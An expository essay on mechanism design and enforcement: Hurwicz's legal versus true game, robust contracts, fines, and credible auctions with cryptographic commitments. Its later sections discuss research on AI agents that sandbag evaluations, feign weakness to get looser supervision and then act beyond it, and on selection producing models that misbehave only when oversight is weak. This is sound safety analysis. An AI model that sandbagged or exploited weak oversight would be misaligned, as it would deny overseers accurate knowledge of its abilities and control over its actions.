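Brown University's example is an auction in which the winner pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid half their value, so Ann, who values the item at 10, bids 5, and Ben, who values it at 8, bids 4. Ann wins and pays 8. M* asks bidders for their values, halves them, and runs this auction with the halved values as bids. Ann reports 10, Ben reports 8, and Ann pays Ben's reported value of 8, so M* is the ordinary second-price auction.

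The principle lets economists prove that no mechanism can achieve a goal, including mechanisms nobody has invented, by checking only the truthful direct ones. The proof resembles the reduction for counter mode, in which program B ran the attacker A as a component. But B worked with any A, while M* must be built with the specific strategy it plays for each player, and that strategy has to beat only the alternatives in Sᵢ.

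Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, states the principle for players who also act after they report. He imagines a trustworthy mediator who hears each report in confidence and then recommends an action to each player. The mediator works out how each player would have lied and disobeyed in the original mechanism, and recommends the actions they would have taken. If a player could gain by lying to this mediator, they could also have gained in the original mechanism by acting as if their private information were different.

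One of his examples shows how much the confidentiality matters. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all combinations equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Suppose the mediator recommends a trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at a price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at $0 and reports honestly gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, they get $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45.

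Myerson's improved plan removes this temptation. If both traders are eager, they trade at $50. If only one is eager, the mediator calls off the trade one time in six, and otherwise sets a price that gives the eager trader a profit of $20. An eager seller now expects $33.33 whether she lies or tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie. Myerson adds in a footnote that this depends on the traders talking to the mediator separately. An eager seller who finds out that the buyer has reported being eager gets $50 from honesty and an average of $66.67 from lying. The incentive constraints only compare one report with another, so they don't rule out gains from eavesdropping.

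The principle can also fail when players have too few moves. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) explains that it holds when any type can report any other type, but not always when some types cannot pass for others. Suppose a school wants to give a prize to intermediate and advanced students but not beginners. Beginners can pass for intermediate, and intermediate students can pass for advanced, but beginners can't pass for advanced. A truthful mechanism has to reward students who say they are intermediate, so beginners will say that too and get the prize. If the school instead rewards only students who say they are advanced, it reaches its goal, because intermediate students can get the prize by lying and beginners can't.

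In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) recover the principle for AI agents by ruling out such cases. Their agents can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so if agent X can pass for Y and Y can pass for Z, then X can also pass for Z. The designer doesn't know which actions a given agent can take, but does know the full list of possible actions, "a known finite universe". Some work on contracts doesn't assume that the designer knows even this list.

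### Why a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz pointed out that the definition of a Nash equilibrium compares legal strategies only with other legal strategies, so a player at equilibrium may still have plenty to gain from an illegal move. He was disputing a claim he occasionally heard, that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player can gain by departing from it alone.

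He therefore distinguished the legal game, which contains only the strategies that the rules permit, from the true game, which contains every feasible strategy, legal or not, along with its actual consequences. The designer wants people to use only legal strategies, but they can always choose any feasible one.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It notes that agents can break a law, and uses the term "law-imposed game" only for the hypothetical case in which everyone obeys and only lawful actions are available.

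Hurwicz's opponents also assumed that the outcome function takes effect without anyone having to carry it out. Hurwicz's example is Social Security, where a statute determines who receives payments, but agencies have to check claims and collect the money. In the auction, somebody has to open the envelopes and charge Ann 8, and that person may cheat too.

Hurwicz considered a strict test of enforcement, under which every illegal strategy is worse for the player than some legal one, whatever the other players do. He thought this test was too demanding because someone who normally obeys the law may not want to when everyone else is breaking it.

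### Myerson's condition and its critics

Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, turned this into a weaker formal condition. Let Cᵢ be the legal strategies of player i, and let Dᵢ be the larger set of everything the player can do. Let Uᵢ be the player's payoff, and let c₋ᵢ stand for the choices of all the other players. The legal game is *enforceable* if, for every player i, every legal c₋ᵢ, and every illegal strategy dᵢ, there is a legal strategy cᵢ with

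Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, cᵢ) > Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, dᵢ).

Mechanism design assumes that as long as everyone else plays legally, a player's best reply is also legal. In Myerson's chess example, either player could grab the other's king at any moment, but the damage to their reputation outside the game would outweigh the benefit of winning.

Myerson equates this condition with an idea from game theorists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull, the *curb set* ("closed under rational behavior"). A curb set contains some strategies for each player, such that players who expect the others to stay inside it have no reason to leave it. A true game can have many curb sets, and Myerson counts this in favour of his definition. Anybody can write a rival constitution, but the existing one survives because people expect each other to follow it and to punish those who don't, so tradition helps decide which rules hold.

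Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object that Myerson's condition is not enough if players coordinate on an illegal equilibrium they prefer. Suppose two inspectors can each stay honest or take bribes. An honest inspector earns 2. A corrupt one loses 5 if the other is honest and reports it, but gains 6 if the other is corrupt too. Honesty is the best reply to honesty, so Myerson's condition holds. But if both are corrupt, neither gains by becoming honest, and each earns three times as much as when both are honest. Trockel and Haake think a mechanism inspires confidence only if everyone trusts that each individual offender will be punished.

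Myerson's condition seems a good description of how real institutions last. But it is a weak guarantee, because it covers only one player cheating while the others are honest, not two or more cheating together.

Trockel and Haake also find the link to curb sets "more subtle" than Myerson suggests. Basu and Weibull's players may be unsure what the others will do, and they choose what is best on average given their beliefs, whereas Myerson's formula takes the others' choices as fixed. In a simple example, Ben chooses Left or Right, and Ann earns 10 if she makes the same choice and 0 if she doesn't. She can also break the rules by paying a spy 2 to find out Ben's choice and then match it, which leaves her 8. Whichever Ben chooses, Ann's best legal reply earns 10, so the legal game meets Myerson's condition. But if Ann thinks Left and Right are equally likely, either legal choice earns 5 on average,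 and she does better by paying the spy. Myerson's formula doesn't account for illegal moves that are profitable because they bring information, and such moves are the main worry in a sealed-bid auction.

As an alternative, Trockel and Haake point to Gerard Debreu's "social system" of 1952, in which the legality of one person's action depends on what the others do. They describe a committee that can decide only if at least half its members attend. One member may stay home, but if more than half do, their joint behaviour is illegal. A separate list of legal moves for each member can't express this rule.

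It is also difficult to write the list in advance. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu agrees that a constitution is best thought of as a set of permitted strategies for each person. But he notes that its drafters must rule out strategies before they know what game people will be playing, and that this is not easy to formalise.

### What the fine has to be

Suppose Ann can suppress Ben's bid. Her legal profit is 2. The seller has set a minimum price of 1, so without Ben's bid she would pay 1 and gain 9. With probability p the seller detects the fraud, cancels the sale and fines her F. On average, cheating earns her

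9(1 − p) − pF.

To deter her, the seller must keep this below 2, which means that

F > 7/p − 9.

| Probability of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 691 |

Ann gains 7 more by cheating successfully than by bidding honestly. If the seller catches her, she loses the 9 and pays the fine, and 9 plus the fine must exceed 7/p.

Myerson reports a similar rule that Gary Becker and George Stigler derived in 1974 for officials who could abuse their power. The rewards that an official would forfeit if caught must be worth at least the profit from the abuse divided by the probability of detection. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a formula of the same form. The smallest penalty that makes truthful reporting dominant is the gain from a false report divided by q, which determines how heavily the penalty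 counts against that report. The proof assumes that q is above zero for every profitable false report, because no penalty would be large enough to deter one if its q were zero.

Fines also have a ceiling, because nobody can pay more than they own. If Ann has only 50, fines can deter her from fraud, and so enforce the legal game, only if the seller catches at least about 12 percent of frauds.

The probability of detection depends on how well Ann hides what she does and how well the seller checks. If the fine is 20 and the seller catches half of all frauds, cheating loses Ann 5.5 on average. If she learns to hide her fraud better, so that the seller catches only one in ten, the same fraud earns her 6.1 on average, although the rules, the fine and the list of moves haven't changed. So the claim that the legal game is enforceable depends on an assumption about Ann's ability to evade detection.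 That ability is a capability, and Myerson's condition includes it only implicitly, through the payoff Uᵢ.

Suppressing bids is a real problem on blockchains. *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (2023) analyses a second-price auction in which a bidder can bribe the proposer, the participant who assembles the next batch of entries, to leave out rival bids. Bidders attach public tips to get their bids included, and the briber can use these tips to work out the private bids and decide whether the bribe is worth paying. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* notes that the proposer may also enter its own bid after seeing the others.

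The 2023 paper proposes remedies that do not rely on fines. One has several proposers work at once and lets bidders make their tips depend on how many proposers include the bid. A bidder can then promise a large tip to a proposer who is the only one to include it, which makes bribing all the proposers expensive. This lowers the profit from cheating, so it can work even if nobody identifies the cheat.

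### Who guards the guardians?

Whoever imposes the fine may also take bribes. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the sequence never ends. Hurwicz thought the problem was less hopeless than that, because many rules are enforced in practice.

One way to end the chain is to close it into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes a guard honest. But the two corrupt inspectors also form a circle, so something has to stop the guards from colluding.

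Elections can help, because voters who suffer from corrupt officials can vote out the supervisors who tolerate them. Officials' ambition can also help. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to their own superiors. Higher judicial officials stopped this with a sting operation, which advanced their careers.

Paying guards well is another option, but it brings back the problem of detection. In Myerson's model, a ruler sees how often crises occur in a province but not whether its governor is corrupt. If corruption brings the governor γ a year and raises the yearly rate of crises from α to β, each crisis must reduce the governor's future rewards by γ/(β − α) to deter it. If corruption is worth 3 a year and raises the rate from 1 crisis to 2, the penalty is 3, but if a more discreet governor raises the rate only to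 1.1, the penalty is 30.

These promised rewards also tempt the ruler, who can convict an innocent governor and sell the post to someone else. Myerson concludes that other powerful officials must witness the trial. The ruler depends on their support and would lose their trust by cheating one of them.

Hurwicz put more weight on people he called *intervenors*, who keep the rules out of conviction and have the power, money or standing to make others keep them. He gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. He said such people may be rare but do exist. In his formal terms, an intervenor's preferences rule out their own illegal behaviour. This is an assumption about motive, a kind that cryptographers avoid making about an attacker.

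*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) makes a comparable assumption about every agent. Its agents plan their movements around one another, and their private goals may only settle choices that the legal rules leave open. Under this assumption, the paper's theorem shows that every equilibrium of the true game is legal. The paper calls agents that violate the assumption "defectors", and the theorem does not cover them.

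Hurwicz also mentioned physical barriers, which need no human guard, though he thought them perhaps the least important answer. His examples are spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and a prison island with no boat, too far from shore to swim. Such a barrier removes an illegal move from the true game instead of punishing it. The island holds prisoners whatever they want or plan, provided they can't swim that far or build a boat. So a physical barrier relies on a capability bound, much as encryption does.

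Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, treats restrictions on AI agents as barriers of this sort. He separates the actions an agent can carry out (its capability) from the actions the mechanism permits (its authorization), a distinction close to Hurwicz's between true and legal strategies. But Tian assumes that technology can enforce the authorization, for example by cutting off access to tools or computing power, so his agents choose only among actions that are both feasible and permitted. They can lie about their abilities and ignore recommendations, but they cannot break through a restriction. Anyone who applies the model to a real agent has to show separately that the agent lacks the means to break through its restrictions.

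## Can incentives be designed when the agent's possible actions are unknown?

The theorems about auctions and voting assume that the designer has written down a strategy set. Economists who study contracts have asked what a designer can guarantee without a complete list of possible actions. They call the designer the *principal* and the person who does the work the *agent*. The principal cannot watch the agent work, so pay can depend only on what the agent produces.

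### A landlord who does not know what the work costs

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, analysed an early version of the problem. A landlord lets a worker farm some land and announces in advance how much of the harvest the worker may keep. A harvest of y takes the worker ay² of effort, measured in units of the crop, and the landlord does not know a.

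If the worker keeps a fixed share k, he or she picks the harvest y that maximises ky − ay². This gives y = k/(2a), and the landlord receives k(1 − k)/(2a), which is largest when k is one half, whatever the value of a. If a is 0.01, an even split produces a harvest of 25 and the landlord gets 12.5. The landlord would get 11.1 if the worker kept either one third or two thirds.

A landlord who knew the value of a could earn more by setting a harvest target. If a were 0.01, the landlord could demand a harvest of 50, pay the worker barely more than the 25 it costs him to produce, and keep nearly 25. The even split earns the landlord half of the best possible amount, whatever the value of a. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that no other payment schedule guarantees as large a fraction, even if it has jumps and kinks.

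If the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, another schedule does at least as well as the even split with every possible worker and better with some. Even without such a limit, the landlord knows a good deal about the worker's options, because the worker chooses only how much of one crop to grow and the cost follows a known formula.

### Guarding against actions nobody has listed

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, dropped the formula. In his model, each action has a cost to the agent and produces an output that may be partly random. The principal knows a set A₀ of actions that the agent can take. The agent's true set A includes A₀ and may include any other actions. The principal announces a contract that sets the pay for each level of output, and pay can't be negative. The agent, who knows all of A, picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. The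 principal judges a contract by its worst expected result over every A that includes A₀.

Suppose the contract gives the agent a share α of output, and let V be the most the agent could earn, after costs, from a known action.

1. The agent's best action earns at least V after costs, because extra options cannot make the agent worse off.
2. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected pay before costs is also at least V.
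3. For every unit the agent is paid, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units.

The principal therefore expects at least

((1 − α)/α) × V.

In the landlord example, if the only known action is to grow wheat, which yields 100 and costs the worker 36, then V is 100α − 36.

| Worker's share α | V | Landlord's guarantee | Landlord's income if the worker grows wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
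| 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 14.6 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 6 | 10 |

The guarantee equals 136 − 100α − 36/α. It is largest at α = √(36/100) = 0.6, where it equals (√100 − √36)² = 16.

Suppose the worker can also let a neighbour graze sheep on the land, which the landlord had not thought of. Grazing brings in 41 and takes no effort. The worker would get 24.6 from grazing and 24 from wheat, so he chooses grazing, and the landlord receives 16.4. If grazing brought in 39, the worker would get 23.4 from it and would grow wheat instead. Any unlisted action that would leave the landlord with less than 16 would also pay the worker less than 24, so the worker won't choose it.

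A landlord who believed that wheat was the only option might instead pay 37 for a harvest of 100 and nothing for less, keeping 63. But suppose the worker can also scatter the seed and go home, which costs nothing and yields 100 one year in thirty. Scattering seed would earn the worker an average of 1.23 a year, compared with 1 for growing wheat properly, so the worker would choose it and the landlord's average income would fall to 2.1. Under the 60 percent share, the worker would average only 2 from scattering seed, compared with 24 from growing wheat properly.

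An unknown action can benefit the agent and harm the principal. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. For example, the sheep raise the worker's payoff from 24 to 24.6 but cut the landlord's from 40 to 16.4. The share ties the landlord's income to the worker's pay before costs, and a low-effort action can lower both while leaving the worker better off.

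### Why a straight line is best

Carroll also proves that no contract of any shape guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share does. Any contract can be drawn as a curve showing the agent's pay at each level of output. An action with random results can have an average output and pay anywhere in the region that the curve encloses. The agent accepts only points that pay at least V, and the worst of these for the principal lies on the edge of the region. A straight line can be drawn that touches the region at that point and lies on or above the rest of it. Used as a contract, this line pays at least as much as the original for every output, so the agent's minimum does not fall, and the principal does no worse than at the point where the line touches the region. If the line pays something for zero output, the principal can deduct that amount from every payment without changing what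 the agent chooses.

Other contracts can guarantee as much as the best share. In the wheat example, paying a bonus of 60 for a harvest of 100 and nothing for a smaller harvest also guarantees 16. Carroll rules out such ties when every known action other than doing nothing could produce any level of output.

The theorem still holds under several changes to what the principal knows. It holds even if the agent has only one unknown action, because one is enough to produce the worst case. A straight-line contract is also still optimal when the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of output. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a version in which the principal knows every action's cost and average result but not how the results vary, and a fixed share is again best.

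Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee, but choosing the contract at random does. Carroll suspected that randomizing would help because no single set of actions is the worst case for every contract. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) credits Kambhampati with proving that choosing randomly between two shares guarantees more than any fixed contract. It then shows that the advantage of randomizing can be arbitrarily large, even if the principal knows only one useful action. So 16 is the most the landlord can guarantee without randomizing.

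### What the guarantee still assumes

Carroll's theorem holds for every set of actions that includes the known ones, much as the theorem about counter mode holds for every algorithm. It doesn't require a list of what the agent might do because it relies on the agent's motive. The agent takes an action only if it pays at least as well as a known one.

This is why Carroll assumes that costs are never negative. A negative cost is a private benefit, something the agent gets from an action besides pay. Suppose the worker could earn up to 28 by using the landlord's tractor for jobs elsewhere. The calculation is then the same as if wheat cost 64 instead of 36, so the best share rises to 0.8 and the guarantee falls to 4. If private benefits could reach 64, the wheat's value minus its cost, no contract would guarantee the landlord anything. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent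 might steal the whole output. It also doesn't suit saboteurs, whom cryptographers do design for, since a worker who would pay a lot to see the crop burn has a large private benefit from burning it.

The contract also depends on measuring output correctly. If the worker controls the scales and can record a harvest of 100 when nothing grew, the landlord pays 60 and receives nothing. The argument fails at step 3 because the recorded output that determines the pay no longer matches what the landlord receives. The landlord therefore has to secure the scales, even without having to list ways of farming. Similarly, a cryptographer has to list the channels even when the attack is left unspecified.

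Measuring output accurately is not enough if the measure leaves out something valuable. For example, a worker paid by the harvest may exhaust the soil. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* shows that strong incentives for one activity become less desirable when other activities that compete for the agent's time are harder to measure.

The rule that pay never falls below zero costs the landlord money. Without it, the landlord could charge a fixed rent of 64 and let the worker keep the whole harvest. A worker whose only option was the wheat would just break even, and the landlord would get 64 whatever else the worker could do.

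### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), the principal, unlike Carroll's, does not know that the list of actions is incomplete. The agent reveals only some actions, and the principal writes the most profitable contract for those. Suppose the worker has two methods of producing a harvest of 100, one costing 36 and the other 9, and reveals only the first. The landlord offers a little over 36 for the harvest, and the worker uses the cheaper method and keeps about 27.

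The worker gains by pretending to be less able, which is easier than pretending to be more able because the landlord could ask for a demonstration of greater ability. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose true type limits what they can report, and worked out when the revelation principle holds for them. Their *nested range condition* requires that if X can pass for Y, X can also pass for anyone Y can pass for. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) uses a model that meets this condition, and links the condition to cases where people can hide evidence but not fabricate it.

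The school prize example failed this condition because intermediate students could pass for advanced ones but beginners could not. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, repairs an example of the same form by separating what people claim from the evidence they must show. The school would let students state their level and require anyone who says "intermediate" to pass the advanced test. Intermediate students can do this and beginners can't, so everyone can now tell the truth. Without such a repair, *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

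Bergemann and colleagues build on this work to model AI agents whose abilities and aims are both unknown. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program. The agent's type t has four parts:

- the actions it can carry out, such as the patches it is able to write
- its preferences, which may differ from the company's
- its beliefs about what is wrong before it looks
- the information it will get when it does look

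In symbols, t = (A[t], u[t], h[t], π[t]). The set A[t] is a subset of a known finite set A of actions. The utility u[t] depends on the action and on the true state of the world, here the actual flaw. The belief h[t] assigns a probability to each state, and π[t] gives the probability, in each state, of each signal the agent might see.

The agent first reports a type, and the mechanism returns a plan that recommends an action for each signal. The agent then sees its signal and acts. It receives a reward in addition to the payoff from its own preferences, and a reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition. Bergemann and colleagues also count test scores, conduct during a trial period and behaviour in training as reports, since a designer can make later treatment depend on any of these.

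The relation t ⊵ t′ means that type t can pass every test that type t′ can pass. An agent of type t may report t′ only if t ⊵ t′. This relation meets Green and Laffont's condition.

Myerson's version of the revelation principle for players who act after they report then holds, so the designer need only consider mechanisms in which agents report honestly and obey. The designer must check combinations of lying and disobeying as well as each on its own, because an agent might profit only from doing both. For example, it could pretend to be weak, receive loose supervision, and then do something that a weak agent could not do.

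### Which behaviour rewards can support

Suppose the repair agent's tests point to either a minor or a major flaw, and only the agent sees the result. The company wants a small patch for a minor flaw and a rewrite for a major one. The agent likes rewriting in both cases:

| | Small patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff when the flaw is minor | 5 | 8 |
| Agent's payoff when the flaw is major | 4 | 9 |

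The company can add a reward for the small patch. The reward must be at least 3 for the agent to patch a minor flaw, and at most 5 to keep the agent from patching a major one, so a reward of 4 works. If rewriting a major flaw were worth only 6 to the agent, the upper limit would fall to 2, and no reward would meet both conditions.

We can see this from the payoffs without searching for a reward. In the first case, the company's plan gives the agent 5 + 9 = 14 across the two signals, and swapping the actions gives 8 + 4 = 12. In the second case, the plan gives 5 + 6 = 11, and the swap still gives 12. Rewards can't prevent a swap that raises the total, because each action still occurs once, so the rewards add the same amount to both totals.

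Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, called *nested cyclical monotonicity*. Take any signals s₁, s₂, … , sₖ and arrange them in a circle. Let a(s) be the recommended action after signal s, and U(a, s) the agent's expected payoff from action a after that signal. If the agent moves every recommendation one place round the circle, its total payoff must not rise:

Σ [U(a(sᵢ), sᵢ) − U(a(sᵢ₊₁), sᵢ)] ≥ 0.

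A second condition applies the same test to reports. Let G(t, t′) be what type t expects if it reports t′ and then does whatever suits it best, before any flat bonus for the report itself. For every circle of types in which each can pass for the next,

Σ [G(tᵢ, tᵢ) − G(tᵢ, tᵢ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

G depends on the rewards that support good behaviour after each report, so the second condition contains the first. This is the reason for the word "nested". With finitely many types, rewards that depend only on the report and the action can support a plan exactly when both conditions hold.

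If every agent is strictly stronger or weaker than every other, no such circle of types exists, because the weakest can't pass for the strongest. The second condition then rules nothing out. The designer can attach a flat bonus to a high score, large enough to make honesty the agent's best choice, and weaker agents can't earn it. This works only if the agent values the bonus, and many AI developers instead use test scores to decide what the agent is permitted to do.

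### When an evaluation helps

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. Bergemann and colleagues examine it in a simple model where the designer controls only permissions. The right action is a number θ, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent sees θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and the human's loss is the squared difference between the action taken and θ. An agent of capability c can take any action up to c. After the evaluation, the designer caps the agent's actions.

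With a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the agent overshoots θ by 0.3 until θ reaches 0.4 and then stays at 0.7. A higher cap would let it follow high values of θ more closely but would also let it overshoot more often. The two effects balance at a cap of 1 − b, so a designer who knew the agent's type would choose 1 − b, or c if c is lower.

Two of the bias formulas that Bergemann and colleagues plot give the numbers below. In each case, suppose the two agents are equally likely.

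| | Capability | Bias | Best cap if the designer knows the type | Best cap when agents can sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability: weaker agent | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bias falls with capability: stronger agent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bias rises with capability: weaker agent | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Bias rises with capability: stronger agent | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

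When bias falls with capability, the evaluation works perfectly, because the stronger agent would lose freedom by failing the test and the weaker one cannot pass it. When bias rises with capability, the designer wants to restrict the stronger agent more, but that agent can fail the test on purpose and get the weaker agent's cap of 0.78. The designer can then do no better than give both agents the same cap, 1 − √((0.22² + 0.30²)/2), or about 0.74, so the evaluation is useless.

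In the second case, the common cap raises the average loss by only about 1 percent compared with knowing each agent's type, because the two ideal caps are close together, so "useless" does not mean that the human loses much. If bias is highest at middling capability, the best policy gives middling agents a common cap and the most capable ones a looser cap.

The model assumes the designer knows exactly how bias varies with capability, so the results don't help a designer who cannot tell which case applies. The failure in the second case also depends on the designer using only permissions. A bonus for a high score could separate the two agents if the stronger one valued the bonus more than the extra freedom.

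The agent doesn't have to understand any of this. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the remaining models will tend to be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak. This selection can produce the same pattern without the agent planning to deceive.

### The universe that the designer must still know

The designer still needs to list every element of the universe A. Bergemann and colleagues note that each element can be a whole sequence of steps, such as everything an agent does in a week, which makes the model more general and the list far longer. Tian models the steps one at a time, so that an agent can gain wider permissions by first behaving well.

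The proof uses the universe to ban every action that the plan does not recommend. In practice, a designer could try to get the same effect by listing a few permitted actions and blocking everything else. The designer would not have to list the whole universe, but the approach would work only if the agent could not get past the block.

Rewards are also limited by what the designer can measure. They can produce the ideal result if the designer can observe both the action and the true state exactly, but they are useless if the designer can observe neither.

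Carroll can allow for unknown actions because he assumes the agent wants to maximize pay minus effort. Bergemann and colleagues allow the agent's aims to be unknown, but they need to know the full set of possible actions. They leave robustness to unknown actions, similar to Carroll's, to future work. A contract for an agent whose aims and possible actions are both unknown would need something to replace both assumptions.

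## Can cryptography confine players to the listed moves?

Carroll's contracts handle unlisted actions through an assumption about the agent's motives. A designer can also try to make unlisted actions impossible, as Hurwicz's prison island does for prisoners who can't swim to shore. Researchers have used cryptography to do this in auctions, mainly to restrain the auctioneer, a player the earlier theorems assumed to be honest.

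### An auctioneer who cheats unnoticed

Naor and colleagues warned that when the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees the bids can invent that second bid. If Ann bids 10 and Ben bids 5, the auctioneer can charge Ann 9 instead of 5. Ann can't tell, because Ben might well have bid 9, and Ben learns only that he lost.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auctioneer's deviation from the rules *safe* if whatever each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that an honest auction with different rival bids would have looked the same to that bidder. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation would leave the auctioneer better off than following the rules. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged an elderly regular customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. The customer had mailed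 in his bids and trusted the auctioneer.

They prove a trilemma about auctions that earn the seller as much as possible. Such an auction can have any two of the properties in this table, but not all three:

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Truthful bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
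| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

The theorem assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same known distribution. In a first-price auction, Ann's own bid sets her price, so the auctioneer can't raise it by inventing a rival bid. But she gains nothing by bidding her full value, so she bids less. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that Ben is still bidding at 8, but doesn't know that Ann would go as high as 10. If Ann quits, the auctioneer has no buyer. Akbarpour and Li show that this risk outweighs the gain from pretending if the auction starts from the best minimum price.

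This definition also contains a list. Akbarpour and Li assume that each bidder sees whether they get the object and what they pay. They note that this assumption rules out an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies to several bidders.

The first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has a secret cost. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a minimum price of 1, and one with a cost of 0.7 should set it at 2. But a seller with a cost of 0 can tell Ann that the minimum is 1, receive a bid of 5/3, and then tell Ben that the minimum is 2. Ben bids 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller still has Ann's bid. The seller receives 1.83 on average instead of 1.67, and neither bidder can detect the deception,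 because an honest seller might have quoted either minimum. The ascending auction remains credible, and so does the first-price auction if the seller announces the minimum publicly.

*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers online platforms that cannot commit to any rule. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In a first-price auction, each bids half their value. A platform that receives a bid of 0.4 can work out that the bidder's value is 0.8 and demand 0.8. The bidder gains nothing by refusing, so the bidder's promise never to pay more than the bid is not believable.

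### Locking in a bid

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma with a second round and a *commitment scheme*, which works like a locked box. A bidder combines the bid m with a random number r and sends out c = Commit(m, r). Later the bidder reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c to check them. The scheme needs three properties:

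- It is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about m.
- It is *binding* if nobody with limited computing power can find a different bid m′ and a number r′ that produce the same c.
- It is *non-malleable* if nobody can turn c into a commitment to a related bid, such as m + 1, without knowing m.

In the Pedersen scheme, c = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public members of a group of numbers. The hardness assumption is that nobody can find the power x for which gˣ = h. For any c and any bid m, exactly one r fits, so c reveals nothing about the bid. Someone who found two ways to open the same c, (m, r) and (m′, r′), could calculate x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r), which is infeasible under the assumption.

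On its own, this scheme is malleable. Ben could multiply Ann's c by g to get a commitment to one more than her bid. He would not know her bid, but he could open his commitment once she opened hers. Ferreira and Weinberg suggest adding digital signatures to prevent this.

### Why commitments alone are not enough

Ferreira and Weinberg's first version has two rounds:

1. Each bidder commits to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone.
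2. Each bidder reveals their bid, and the auctioneer forwards the revealed bids.

The highest revealed bid then wins at the second-highest price, and any bid that its owner hasn't revealed counts as zero.

The auctioneer can no longer turn Ben's 5 into a 9 after seeing Ann's 10. The auctioneer can still easily invent extra bidders online, but has to choose their bids before seeing any real ones. If the auctioneer had to reveal all the fake bids, those bids would only act as a minimum price, and the honest auction already uses the best minimum.

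But the auction can't force anyone to reveal a bid. It also can't wait forever, because a bidder may lose their connection or disappear on purpose to block the sale. If the auction started again, the auctioneer could use what the first attempt revealed.

Suppose the auctioneer commits to seven fake bids: 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. When Ann reveals 10 and Ben reveals 5, the auctioneer reveals the 7 and the 9 and hides the other five. Ann pays 9 instead of 5, so the auctioneer gains 4. Because the fake bids rise in small steps, the auctioneer can stop revealing them just below whatever Ann bid.

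Ferreira and Weinberg solve this by charging a fine for each hidden bid and paying it to the winner. With a fine of f, hiding five bids costs 5f, so this attack is no longer profitable once f exceeds 4/5 = 0.8.

But a fine of 0.8 would not protect the auction in general. If the auctioneer had made only two fake bids, 9 and 11, hiding one would bring the same gain of 4, so the fine would have to exceed 4. A single fake bid of 9 would earn the auctioneer 4 without any fine, but if all the real bids were below 9, the auctioneer would either lose the sale or pay a fine. The designer therefore needs a fine large enough that no set of fake bids is profitable on average, given the values bidders are likely to have.

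### How large the fine has to be

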